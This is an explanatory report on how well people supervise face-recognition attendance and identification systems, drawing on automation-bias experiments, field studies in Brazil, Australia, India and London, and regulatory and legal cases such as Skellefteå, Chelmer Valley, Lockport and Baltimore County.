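Of the 160 participants in the 2024 experiment, 130 said they trusted the system to help them. They gained more from it than the others did, but were worse at catching its errors. The system gave each participant a wrong answer on two pairs. Those who trusted it judged an average of 1.06 of these pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for the others. Without the system's answer, both groups judged about 1.55 out of two similar pairs correctly.

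A supervisor who approved every entry would score 95 per cent on this test without catching any errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad way for a school to judge its supervisor. A better measure is how many wrong entries the supervisor corrects and how many correct entries the supervisor changes to wrong ones.

Some people did improve on the system's accuracy. Fifteen of the 160 got every pair right with its help, and another 22 made only one mistake. These people tended to be good at matching faces already and to trust automation. People's confidence in their own ability did not predict how good they were, so asking for volunteers would probably not find the most accurate people.

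#### Time pressure

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who saw the faces for two seconds changed their answer more often after seeing the system's than people who had ten seconds. Because the system was usually right, the two-second group's final accuracy was only slightly lower, at 77.6 per cent compared with 79.8 per cent.

On the pairs that the system got wrong, its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44 per cent when they saw the faces for two seconds and by 31 per cent when they saw them for ten. That difference was not statistically significant, and each block of the test contained only two such pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hurried supervisor accepts more errors. People also had unlimited time to answer, whereas a teacher with 30 children waiting at the gate has to look and decide quickly.

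### False matches from newer software

Better software makes fewer false matches, but a person may find the remaining ones harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained reviewers false matches from four current commercial algorithms. Each reviewer saw nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person, without being told the algorithm's answer.

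The researchers sorted the false matches by how strict a threshold they would pass. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of those in the loosest group, which would pass only thresholds that let through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people. They accepted 21 per cent of those in the strictest group, where the thresholds let through between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Some algorithms' false matches were nearly twice as deceptive as those of other algorithms with similar accuracy.

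Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human oversight less effective, but strict settings also leave far fewer false matches to review. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these miss rates would accept roughly 90. At one in 100,000, there are ten false matches, and reviewers would accept about two. A school should not loosen its threshold to give its reviewer errors that are easier to spot. A strict threshold produces more false non-matches, but a class teacher is well placed to correct them.

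Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches, partly because of the test's design. The researchers chose the least similar true matches, counted "not sure" as a rejection and showed three times as many different-person pairs as same-person pairs. Even so, a school that asks a clerk to confirm every entry from pictures could record many more false absences than the software alone would.

The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a remote identification would lead to fewer false matches being accepted but more true ones being rejected. If two reviewers with these error rates worked independently, both would accept only about 4 per cent of the strictest group of false matches, but only 45 per cent of the true ones. Different people tend to misjudge the same pairs of faces, so in practice both effects would be smaller.

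### Why people miss rare errors

In most of these experiments, a large share of the pairs show different people. A real register may contain hundreds of correct entries for each false match, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger. Participants missed 25 per cent of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

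One cause is fatigue, since people get worse at spotting different-person pairs over a long session. Another is that expecting a match is usually sensible. Suppose a clerk has a *d′* of 1.8, about what reviewers reached on the loosest group of false matches in the 2026 experiment, and wants to make the fewest mistakes overall. If a share *p* of the records is wrong, the clerk should shift the criterion from its neutral position towards "same" by ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d′*. The table shows the result under the usual assumption that similarity follows two normal curves of equal width.

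| Share of records that are wrong | Wrong records missed | Correct records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 99% | 0.002% |

With one wrong record in 300, the clerk makes the fewest mistakes by approving almost everything. A clerk who kept the neutral criterion would reject about 55 correct records to have a good chance of finding the wrong one. Even a clerk who treats missing an error as ten times as serious as rejecting a correct record would still miss about 84 per cent of the errors. Real people move in the same direction, though Papesh and Goldinger's figures suggest that they do not adjust this far.

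So a school can't expect a supervisor who scrolls through every accepted face to catch many errors. It could instead give them a short list of the entries with the lowest match scores, where errors should be more common. In the earlier invented example, the list would include Meera in poor light and the sister the software mistook for her. It would not include false matches with high scores, so someone would still have to check the names against the faces in the room now and then.

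White and colleagues suggest measuring performance at work by mixing cases with known answers into the real ones. A school could do this with a copy of the register, so that no false entry reaches a parent or the lunch system.

### Ways of showing the result

#### A score or a verdict

Mueller and colleagues tested whether people do better with a similarity score than with a plain "match" or "mismatch". They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which were of different people, along with the output of real software. The software made no errors on the set, and participants were told it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in similar tests, but none of the 110 participants got every pair right.

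The 54 people who saw a score and the 56 who saw only the verdict improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match", so they made more mistakes on the rare mismatched pairs that mattered most. Their confidence also rose as much for borderline results as for clear ones, while people who saw the score changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold.

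A register that shows only "present" resembles the verdict, so this is an argument for showing the supervisor the match score. But the score can mislead too. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a perpetrator's face with three candidates, who were randomly assigned confidence scores. Participants thought the candidate with the high score looked most like the perpetrator. A score is useful for deciding which entries to check, but someone checking a high-scoring false match might do better without seeing the score.

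Background information had a similar effect. Participants most often misidentified the candidate whose randomly assigned biography suggested guilt. In a school, a note that Divya often plays truant might influence a clerk deciding whether the face in the picture is hers.

#### The advertised accuracy

Kokje and colleagues showed 94 students predictions from one algorithm, which was right about 93 per cent of the time. They told the students that its accuracy was 95 per cent in one block of the test, 70 per cent in another and unknown in a third. The stated accuracy did not significantly affect how well the students did overall.

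The stated accuracy did affect how students handled errors. The odds of a correct answer were lower when the prediction was wrong than when it was right, by about 86 per cent in the 95 per cent block and about 76 per cent in the 70 per cent block. Students in the 70 per cent block resisted wrong predictions somewhat better but made slightly less use of right ones. A head who repeats the vendor's accuracy figure to staff may therefore make them a little less likely to catch mistakes.

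#### Judging before seeing the answer

A supervisor could also decide first and look at the system's answer afterwards. Participants in the time-pressure experiment did this, but the system's errors still misled some of them. When the system was wrong, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in a third of the cases where they had marked their first answer as a guess, but in only 7 per cent of those where they had marked it as definite. These figures understate how often people gave up a right answer, because the totals include first answers that were already wrong.

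The alternative is to keep the person's and the system's judgements separate and combine them by a fixed rule. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* cites research in which combining one facial examiner's ratings with an algorithm's produced perfect accuracy. Jammu and Kashmir's paper register could serve as the separate human judgement, provided the teacher fills it in before looking at the digital one and does not change it to make the two match.

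### Holding the checker to account

Evidence on accountability comes from outside face recognition. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who did not.

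It therefore seems to matter what people are held accountable for. Jammu and Kashmir's penalties for mismatched registers make teachers answerable for matching registers rather than accurate ones. Making them answerable for accuracy would require someone to check who is in the room and accept honest discrepancies. The experiment lasted only one session, and the students in it weren't risking their jobs, so it can't show whether a real threat of punishment would help or would scare people out of correcting the system.

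The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people acting as overseers would correct discrimination by an AI system. Professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Some participants later said they had put their company's interests first, and they wanted guidance on when to override the system.

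They could reject a recommendation, but that alone did not lead them to correct the bias. An attendance supervisor could have the same difficulty if the camera fails more often on one group of pupils. Each failure looks like an isolated case at the gate, and the pattern appears only when someone adds up the corrections by group. A school that wants its supervisor to find this pattern needs to ask for that count and decide in advance what result would lead it to suspend the system.

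### The teacher in the room and the clerk with the pictures

The face-matching results above come from tests with strangers' faces. Researchers in this field mostly use famous faces to check that participants are paying attention, because they expect almost everyone to match them correctly. Mueller and colleagues call the task trivially easy when the observer knows the face.

In a 1999 experiment closer to a school setting, Mike Burton and colleagues showed people poor-quality security-camera footage of university lecturers and asked them to pick out the lecturers from photographs. Students who knew the lecturers did very well, but students and police officers who did not know them did badly. A class teacher should likewise be able to recognise Meera from a dark or blurred picture that neither the software nor the school's office staff could identify.

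Familiarity should also weaken automation bias. The machine's answer has most influence on people who are unsure, as the time-pressure experiment found. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, likewise found that people relied on the algorithm more when masks hid part of the face. A teacher who has taught a child since September has little reason to be unsure who the child is. But this is an inference from experiments with strangers' faces, and it may not hold for identical twins or for a subject teacher who sees 200 pupils a week.

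People without that knowledge make errors even when they are in the same room as the person they are checking. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. A temporary teacher with a sheet of pupils' photographs has much the same task. The teacher has probably had less practice, although practice did not seem to help the officers.

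A remote clerk has the hardest job, because the clerk usually knows neither child and depends on the camera. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) compares two standard tests of untrained people, who averaged 89.9 per cent with clear, well-lit, front-facing photographs and 66 per cent when pose, lighting and expression varied. The pictures that reach a clerk are likely to be more like the varied ones, since the software will already have processed most of the clear ones.

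The class teacher is still weak at catching false matches. If the software mistakes Meera for Divya and marks Divya present and Meera absent, reading out the absentees' names would reveal the error at once, because Meera would answer. This takes much less time than a full roll call, but it would miss a false match that wrongly marked one pupil present without marking another absent. To catch that error, the teacher also has to look for pupils who are marked present but are not in the room.

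If the two pictures are unclear, the clerk can do little but guess, and the machine's answer will influence the guess. Phoning the classroom will probably work better than looking at the pictures again.

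## Field studies: what staff do when the system is in use

Researchers have published very little on how school staff use face-recognition attendance systems. The best evidence comes from the Brazilian state of Paraná, in one report on the state system and two papers on a single school. Teachers there routinely finish the register by hand, and many avoid the camera when they can. The education department knew that many lessons went ahead without the camera, but neither the report nor the papers describe anyone using the teachers' corrections to fix the system.

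### Australia: the product and its buyers

LoopLearn, an Australian start-up, tested an attendance system in Victoria schools that uses a sensor on the classroom wall. The company told Gizmodo Australia that the sensor takes a single image of the class, software matches the faces, and the image is permanently deleted after the roll call. Biometric Update's *Australian schools testing facial recognition for attendance* says staff can see the result on a web dashboard or a phone app. Sacred Heart College, a Catholic girls' school, tried the system with its Year 11 classes.

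In these accounts, the teacher reads the result. A teacher who reads it immediately can compare it with who is in the room. By the next day the image has been deleted, so if Meera's parents dispute an absence, the school has only the teacher's memory to go on. Deleting the image protects pupils' privacy but makes errors harder to check later. Paraná instead keeps class photographs for a year so that officials can audit them.

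Andrejevic and Selwyn's critical essay *Facial recognition technology in schools* mentions marketing estimates that LoopLearn would save up to 2.5 hours of teacher time a week. Over 25 lessons that is six minutes each, which is probably the entire roll call, so the estimate seems to leave no time for corrections. The essay also explains that schools look like easy customers because they already hold named photographs of every pupil and their population changes slowly.

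In 2018, Victoria's education minister, James Merlino, announced that government schools could use face recognition in classrooms only with the approval of parents, students and the education department. The rule did not cover Catholic and independent schools, and in May 2019 Data Smart Schools' *Facial recognition and facial detection in schools* (2019) still described a "continuing rollout in Melbourne schools". As announced, the rule covered whether a school could start using a system, but not who would correct the register afterwards.

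*Autoroll scripting the emergence of classroom facial recognition* (2023), part of a project led by Andrejevic, follows an automated roll-call product as it enters the local school system. Government oversight of education technology was limited and disjointed, and the paper argues that the industry's enthusiasm for technical fixes helped create trust in its place. With such limited oversight, a head teacher has to rely largely on the seller for information about errors.

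The small delays in a roll call can give a teacher a chance to speak to each pupil and settle the class. Face-recognition attendance systems are designed as if the roll call were only a matter of matching names to faces and these delays were waste. Removing the delays also removes a moment when the teacher would have noticed who was missing.

Selwyn observed staff in schools for another study, but it concerned software that monitors pupils' screens. In *We've Tried to Keep the Beast on a Leash*, Selwyn and Cumbo quote from a training day in January 2022 at which staff were told that students who are not typing are not doing the work. Teachers know that students also work without typing, for example when they read, so such training can teach staff to trust a measurement over what they already know.

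### Upkeep and training

*Cameras in the Classroom*, a 2020 University of Michigan report by Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues, draws its conclusions about face recognition in schools by analogy with experience of older technologies, including security cameras, fingerprinting and breathalysers.

Three of their points concern staff. People make the final decision about a match even when the technology looks automatic, as they do with fingerprints. Keeping a system accurate takes money and training for as long as the school uses it. Local officials have to judge the accuracy of products that differ widely, usually with little regulation to help them. Weak regulation of breathalysers allowed errors in calibrating the devices and interpreting the results. A school could make both kinds of error if nobody rechecked the match threshold after a software update and the office treated every "absent"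 as a fact.

The job of supervising the system may also grow. British secondary schools installed cameras for security but came to use them mostly to monitor pupils' behaviour. A secretary who agreed to check the attendance list could later be expected to use the same system to monitor pupils' movements around the building.

A school can use analogies like these to work out what to budget for, but not how much. Galligan and colleagues did not measure how many hours a week the upkeep takes. They recommend that schools not use face recognition at all, and add that a perfectly accurate system might do more harm because it would make surveillance more effective.

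### Paraná: compulsory on paper

In *Tecnologias de vigilância e educação*, Tavares, Simão and colleagues (2023) mapped 15 cases of face recognition in Brazil's public schools, partly through freedom-of-information requests. The system in the state of Paraná is among the best documented. By May 2023 it was running in 1,667 schools, and that month the state made it the compulsory way to record attendance.

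The main account is *Reconhecimento facial nas escolas públicas do Paraná*, by Israel, Firmino and colleagues (2023). Between October 2022 and September 2023, they collected anonymous statements from teachers, read official documents, and interviewed the education department's technology directorate and Celepar, the state's IT company. They began the study because teachers had complained, and they do not say in their description of the method how many teachers took part. The report is therefore good evidence of what happened in some schools, but it can't reliably show how often. The directorate disputed parts of the report, and the researchers printed its reply in full.

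#### Enrolment on private phones

The department gave each school's management team the job of enrolling pupils but did not provide equipment. Staff who did the work told Israel and colleagues that they had to install an app on their own phones, log in with their personal accounts and photograph each pupil from the front and from both sides.

The app's privacy policy did not mention the role of the people designated to collect the pictures. Israel and colleagues conclude that these people had in effect become handlers of sensitive data. Using a private phone was the normal procedure in Paraná, though in most organisations it would be a workaround for missing equipment.

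#### A roll call, step by step

The teacher selects the class and takes one to four photographs of it. Celepar passes them to Valid, a contractor, whose software cuts out the faces, compares them with the enrolled ones and returns the numbers of the pupils it has recognised. The teacher can then change the entries of pupils the software missed before closing the register.

The teacher makes the final decision on attendance while the pupils are still in the room, unlike the professor in Rao's college design. The newspaper Diário do Noroeste describes one teacher who takes all four photographs so that every pupil appears in two of them. This is sensible, but it takes longer.

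In *Solução de reconhecimento biométrico facial como estratégia para otimizar o processo*, Crepaldi, Morgado and Spolon (2025) timed 20 such roll calls in June 2023. They used a phone with a 48-megapixel camera in six upper-secondary classes at a school in Cascavel, and asked the pupils to arrange themselves so that everyone was visible. In *Percepção dos professores sobre a solução de reconhecimento biométrico facial*, Crepaldi and Morgado (2024) surveyed teachers at the same school later in 2023, and 25 of the 63 replied.

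| | What the state expected | 20 timed roll calls | 25 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils recognised | At least 95% | 91.1% on average, from 77.8% to 100% | 17 reported more than five pupils missed each time |
| Time taken | 30 seconds at most | 2 minutes on average, from 51 seconds to 6 minutes | 10 of the 15 who gave a time said 2 to 5 minutes |
| False matches | None | Not reported | 15 named "recognition errors" as the main fault, of no stated type |

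If the system missed pupils at the same rate as in the timed tests, teachers would have to enter about 106 of the school's 1,187 pupils by hand at each roll call. Schools in Paraná take attendance in every lesson, so over a five-lesson day teachers would make more than 500 entries by hand.

The teachers reported worse results than the tests produced, probably in part because of their equipment. Seven of them took attendance with the classroom's "Educatron", a television and computer on a stand with a low-resolution webcam that is awkward to move. Teachers may also remember the bad days best. All 25 answered the question about missed pupils, although seven said they did not use face recognition at all, so some were presumably describing a system they had stopped using.

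Crepaldi and colleagues attribute the failures partly to pupils who sat in the wrong place or did not cooperate, and partly to the school's internet connection. In two of the tests, the Wi-Fi was so slow that they had to use the teacher's mobile data. They accept that both problems are ordinary in a classroom. They counted how many of the pupils present the software recognised, but gave no figures on false matches, such as absent pupils marked present.

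The time saving is also doubtful. Celepar puts the manual roll call at 7 to 10 minutes a day, or 33 hours a year for each class. Crepaldi and colleagues compare this with two minutes for the app and conclude that the app is faster. That is correct if the 7 to 10 minutes refer to one roll call, but the annual total suggests they cover the whole day. In that case the app saves no time, because five roll calls of two minutes each take 10 minutes.

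#### Going back to the list

Only three of the 25 teachers in Cascavel used face recognition regularly, while 15 used it sometimes. Eight said it made the roll call easier, and 14 said it did not. Crepaldi and Morgado attributed the low use to resistance to new technology, a lack of guidance and a lack of visible benefits. Resistance seems an unnecessary explanation when a teacher has to correct several entries each time they use the system.

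IPO's *Percepção dos professores sobre a plataformização da educação no Estado do Paraná* (2023), a survey for the teachers' union, found similar dissatisfaction among active union members polled in July 2023. According to a union summary, apparently of this poll, more than 80 per cent considered face recognition worse than a manual roll call. The union was already campaigning against the system, so its members are not a neutral sample, but their complaints were specific. They said that the app was slow and froze, and that they often had to start again by hand. They also objected to losing a moment of contact with their pupils.

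The May 2023 order, as quoted by Brazil's data protection regulator, ANPD (2026), allowed teachers to record attendance by hand if the internet was unstable or another technical exception arose during the lesson. By September, teachers were telling Israel and colleagues that they could choose the manual register, and the union called face recognition optional. The researchers found no new rule making it optional, so the change was apparently informal.

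That arrangement suits everyone until something goes wrong. A teacher who takes attendance by hand because the camera works badly is technically covered only for lessons in which a fault occurred. If the department enforced its order, that teacher would have to justify months of manual registers.

#### What the department could see

The department knew about this. It told Israel and colleagues that in May 2023 teachers used face recognition in 51 per cent of lessons, excluding schools with satellite internet and lessons where it was unnecessary or impractical. It also had a dashboard that showed how individual teachers used the online register's features.

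How often a teacher uses the system doesn't show how accurate it is. A head who sees that a teacher used the camera in only half of all lessons may conclude that the teacher needs encouragement. If the dashboard also showed that the teacher corrected six pupils' records each time, the head might send a technician instead.

Paraná had a reason to collect that information, because the contract provides for penalties if average accuracy falls below 95 per cent. It also had the means, because Celepar keeps the class photographs for a year. An official could check 100 manual corrections a month against the photographs and count how many of the pupils were visible but unrecognised. No such check appears in the field studies, and ANPD, which recommended in 2026 that the state suspend the system, also found no evidence of continuous accuracy monitoring.

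According to Diário do Noroeste, a change planned in 2023 would have let teachers reuse the roll call from the previous lesson. This would have saved time but reduced the number of human checks. If the first teacher overlooked a wrong absence, a second teacher who reused the roll call would copy the error. A pupil who left after the first lesson would also still be marked present.

### India: the worker who hands out the food

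A pupil whom the system rejects in Paraná is still in the lesson, but a person whom it rejects in India's nutrition programme can be denied food. The national government made face recognition compulsory from July 2025 for take-home rations at anganwadis, the local centres that serve young children and pregnant and breastfeeding women. The woman who runs the centre photographs the recipient with a phone, and an app called Poshan Tracker compares the picture with one from registration.

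The evidence about what happens next is mostly press reports and complaints by workers' unions, so it gives no reliable failure rate. Workers complained in 2025 of old phones, weak signals and reference photographs that no longer resembled the person. An anganwadi worker often knows the families she serves, so, like Meera's class teacher, she can tell when the app is wrong. She can then scan again, send the woman home, or hand over food that the app has not recorded and perhaps have to explain the missing stock later.

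Front-line staff can also work around a system to cheat. India's rural employment programme required site supervisors to upload photographs of each work crew through an attendance app. In July 2025 the Ministry of Rural Development told the states that some supervisors had uploaded irrelevant pictures, or photographs of other photographs, and ordered local officials to check the images by eye. The app did not match faces, but the case is relevant to schools because the check was possible only while the pictures still existed. LoopLearn's design would have left no pictures to check.

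### What each workaround leaves behind

Most workarounds help the pupil or the recipient immediately, but they can also hide the fault from the people who could fix it, as the table shows.

| Workaround | Where staff used it | What someone reading the register later would see |
|---|---|---|
| More photographs or scans | Paraná | An ordinary "present", unless the software logs failed attempts |
| Entry by hand | Paraná | At best a manual entry, with no reason given |
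| A private phone or mobile data | Paraná, for enrolment and for slow Wi-Fi | Nothing unusual, so the school's equipment seems adequate |
| A paper register | Sindh, on the pilot's first day | A gap or an absence until somebody copies the entry across |

Staff were acting as informal supervisors in all four rows, even where their employer had formally given them part of the work. Of these staff actions, a manual entry is the easiest to turn into a useful report. The app could ask the teacher to choose, with one tap, between "the camera missed this pupil" and "the pupil arrived late". Teachers could answer dishonestly, but the technician would still know which classrooms to visit first.

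Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition* reports that a 2026 Brazilian bill would invalidate attendance recorded by face recognition if there was no way to review it. The bill would also stop schemes from automatically linking these records to welfare benefits.

### London: operators with the job title

Unlike schools, police forces decide in advance who will watch the output, which makes them a useful comparison. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials of live face recognition in London and published their report in 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. When the software raised an alert, officers compared the two faces and decided whether to stop the person.

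Fussey and Murray could analyse 42 alerts. Officers judged 16 of them not credible and 26 credible. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd before anyone reached them, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the software had been wrong about 14 of them and right about eight.

The operators prevented up to 16 mistaken stops but approved at least 14 false matches. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people they dismissed, so some may have been wanted. Even if every dismissal was correct, the operators caught 16 of 30 known errors, or just over half. Fussey and Murray noticed a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to act. This fits the laboratory experiments on automation bias.

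The Metropolitan Police disputed the report's conclusions. It divided false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations can be right. The police figure measures the risk of a false alert for somebody walking past the camera, but a supervisor needs Fussey and Murray's figure, which measures how far an officer should trust an alert.

Practice has changed a good deal since then. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, issued national guidance on live face recognition in 2022. An officer still has to decide whether to approach anyone. The software is also much better. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported about 2,000 alerts, of which it counted ten as false. These are the force's own figures, but the improvement since 2019 is too large to be explained by how it counts false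 alerts. Operators now see far fewer of them, which makes the work easier but, if the experiments on rare errors are a guide, may make the remaining ones harder to catch.

Unlike a clerk in a school office, police operators also learn whether an alert was right, usually within minutes, because the officer who stops the person checks their identity. The force can then record the result. A teacher could provide the same information with almost no effort, because they already know who the pupil is. The school only has to record it and send it to someone who can change the photograph, the camera or the threshold.

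## Investigations, court rulings and incidents

Regulators in Sweden and the UK acted on face recognition in schools because of what an institution had failed to do before switching its system on, and New York State banned the technology in schools after a dispute about security cameras. These are the best-known official cases, and none concerns a wrong attendance mark. A weapon detector in Maryland and Uber's checks on its drivers and couriers provide better evidence of how supervision fails once a system is running. So far, institutions have mostly faced the consequences, though a lawsuit filed in November 2026 also names individual school and police officials.

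| Case | Meant to supervise | Who did | What failed | Who answered for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå, 2018 | Not reported | Not reported | Consent, impact assessment | Municipality | Fine and warning |
| Chelmer Valley, 2023 | Data protection officer, as adviser | Nobody before the launch | Consent, impact assessment | School | Reprimand |
| Lockport, 2020 | Security staff | Security staff, results unknown | Critics disputed the accuracy figures | School district | Statewide ban |
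| Baltimore County, 2025 | Central safety staff | Safety staff, then a principal | The principal missed a cancellation | District, with a lawsuit pending | Retraining |
| Uber drivers, ruling of 2023 | Uber's risk team | Unclear | No proof that the review was real | Uber | Disclosure, later penalties |
| Manjang, settled 2024 | Human reviewers, according to Uber | Disputed | Repeated trouble with face checks | Uber Eats, by settlement | Payment and reinstatement |

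### Skellefteå: a fine for a trial in one class

In late 2018 Anderstorp High School in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested face recognition on 22 students for three weeks, using a camera that filmed them as they entered the classroom. The project, which the school ran with the software company Tieto, also tested tags and phone apps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Technology Creates a Fine Mess in Sweden* reports that it aimed to save the 17,280 hours a year that teachers spent registering students. That number is hard to believe, because over a school year of about 178 days it comes to 97 hours a day, or more than 580 ten-minute roll calls.

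The school kept the data on a computer with no internet connection, inside a locked cabinet. It also got explicit consent from guardians and let students decline, according to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*. But it did not assess the risks or consult the regulator beforehand.

In August 2019 the regulator fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about 20,000 euros); the maximum was 10 million kronor. The Swedish DPA's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) names the municipality as the party fined, although some reports name the school. The regulator found that the trial was more intrusive than taking attendance required, that it had no valid legal basis for using biometric data, and that the school should have carried out an impact assessment and consulted the regulator first. It rejected consent as a legal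 basis because students depend on their school and so cannot refuse freely.

None of these accounts names anyone who watched the camera's output or corrected it. The regulator did not need to know whether anyone did, because even a perfectly supervised trial would have been too intrusive and would have relied on the same invalid consent. It did not fine the teachers who took part or Tieto.

### Chelmer Valley: the officer nobody asked

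Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils, replaced the fingerprint readers in its canteen with face recognition in March 2023. It did not consult its data protection officer, parents or pupils.

According to the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), the school assumed for about eight months that pupils consented unless a parent had opted them out. The ICO considered this invalid because consent requires a positive act, and noted that most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. An opt-out also seems not to meet the Protection of Freedoms Act's requirement for written parental consent, though the reprimand does not mention that Act.

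The school completed an impact assessment in November 2023 and asked pupils for explicit consent. In January 2024 the data protection officer, identified in the reprimand only as "IGS", sent the assessment to the ICO for review because the processing was high-risk. IGS, which the school had bypassed, also confirmed that the school had done no assessment before the launch. The information IGS supplied became the ICO's main evidence.

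The ICO believes the officer would have spotted many of the problems in advance. This is plausible, since a specialist would easily notice an opt-out and a missing assessment. But the officer would not necessarily have made the camera work better. The reprimand does not mention how often the system failed to recognise a child at the till, or who dealt with those failures.

The ICO reprimanded the school as controller but did not fine it or order it to stop. In this decision, it did not reprimand CRB Cunninghams, the supplier and processor. It made non-binding recommendations that the school consider bias and discrimination in its assessment, involve the officer earlier, and document the officer's advice and any resulting changes. That record would let an outsider see whether the officer had any influence.

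Both regulators focused on decisions the institution made before the first scan, while Brazil's regulator, in Paraná, also looked at how the system ran afterwards.

### Lockport: guards who were to check each match

In January 2020 the school district in Lockport, a small city in western New York State, switched on a security system called Aegis, which compared people on camera with a watch list that included sex offenders and suspended staff. The district planned from the start for security staff to check each match before anyone acted on it. After the State Education Department objected to putting pupils on the list, the district agreed to leave them off.

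Despite the human check, the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the department in June 2020 on behalf of parents over its approval of the system. Later that year Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, reported that the supplier, SN Technologies, had misled the district about how accurately its software recognised Black people, and that the system had mistaken broom handles for guns. If the experiments on advertised accuracy apply here, guards who have heard inflated figures may be a little slower to reject a false match.

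In December 2020, a New York State law suspended the use of biometric identification in schools and ordered a study. In September 2023, after the study appeared, the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned schools from buying or using face recognition. Districts can still decide whether to use other biometrics, such as fingerprints.

New York's ban makes no exception for well-supervised systems, so a school there cannot lawfully use an attendance camera that recognises faces. But the ban is not evidence that Lockport's guards did their job badly. There seems to be no published count of the false matches they caught or missed.

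### Baltimore County: a cancelled alert and an armed response

The Baltimore County case concerns an object-detection system, sold by Omnilert, that searches camera images for guns and does not try to identify anyone. The case is relevant here because officials kept a minute-by-minute record of people reviewing an alert correctly and police still arriving with their guns drawn.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was outside the school with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert issued an alert at 7.04, and by 7.06 three people had reviewed and cancelled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). They were the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a state school-safety facilitator who works with the county police.

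At 7.17 the principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the officer phoned the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7.23, seventeen minutes after the cancellation. Allen told reporters that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

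#### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, 15 people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal got it as a text message, opened the video and paused to enlarge the picture. The cancellation arrived as another text, which could easily be missed while zooming in on a pupil's hand. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

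Under the district's procedure, only the central safety staff decide whether an alert is valid. Principals and others receive alerts "for awareness". But a principal who gets a picture of a pupil apparently holding a gun will probably feel obliged to act. The district had made the principal an informal supervisor by sending the alert, but had not provided a reliable way to see what the safety staff had decided.

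The reviewers' decision was also far more informative than the alert, since fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts staff have received since 2023 required a call to the police. The figure does not show how many of the alerts that did require a call involved a real gun.

The inspector general could not verify that principals had received the training the district described, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The office recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. It also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, WMAR reports.

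The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all its administrators. Training might have led the principal to phone the right person first, but it would not stop a zoomed-in picture from hiding a text. A single alert page that changes to "cancelled" when the reviewers cancel the alert would be more reliable.

An attendance system likewise needs to send corrections to everyone who received the original message, preferably in the same place they received it. Suppose the terminal marks Meera absent at 8.30 and notifies the school office and the welfare officer. If her teacher corrects the entry at 8.32 but the correction reaches only the register, the welfare officer may still phone her parents at 8.45.

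#### Bias and blame

The inspector general found no evidence that the system had discriminated against Allen, who is Black. According to The Baltimore Banner, the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of his hand, and does not take race or gender into account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part, and asked whether the principal would have reported white pupils. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Comparing false alerts across groups would show whether this system does, but the newspaper's account describes no such comparison.

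District officials first said that Omnilert had worked as intended. That is defensible if the software is meant to flag possible guns and people are meant to filter out the mistakes, but it leaves the principal as the obvious person to blame, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad events have "multiple failure points". Here they included the format of the messages, the number of recipients, the police response and the principal's call.

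On 17 November 2026, four current and former students sued Omnilert, the school system, the police and individual officials (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). The complaint alleges that the district used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations yet.

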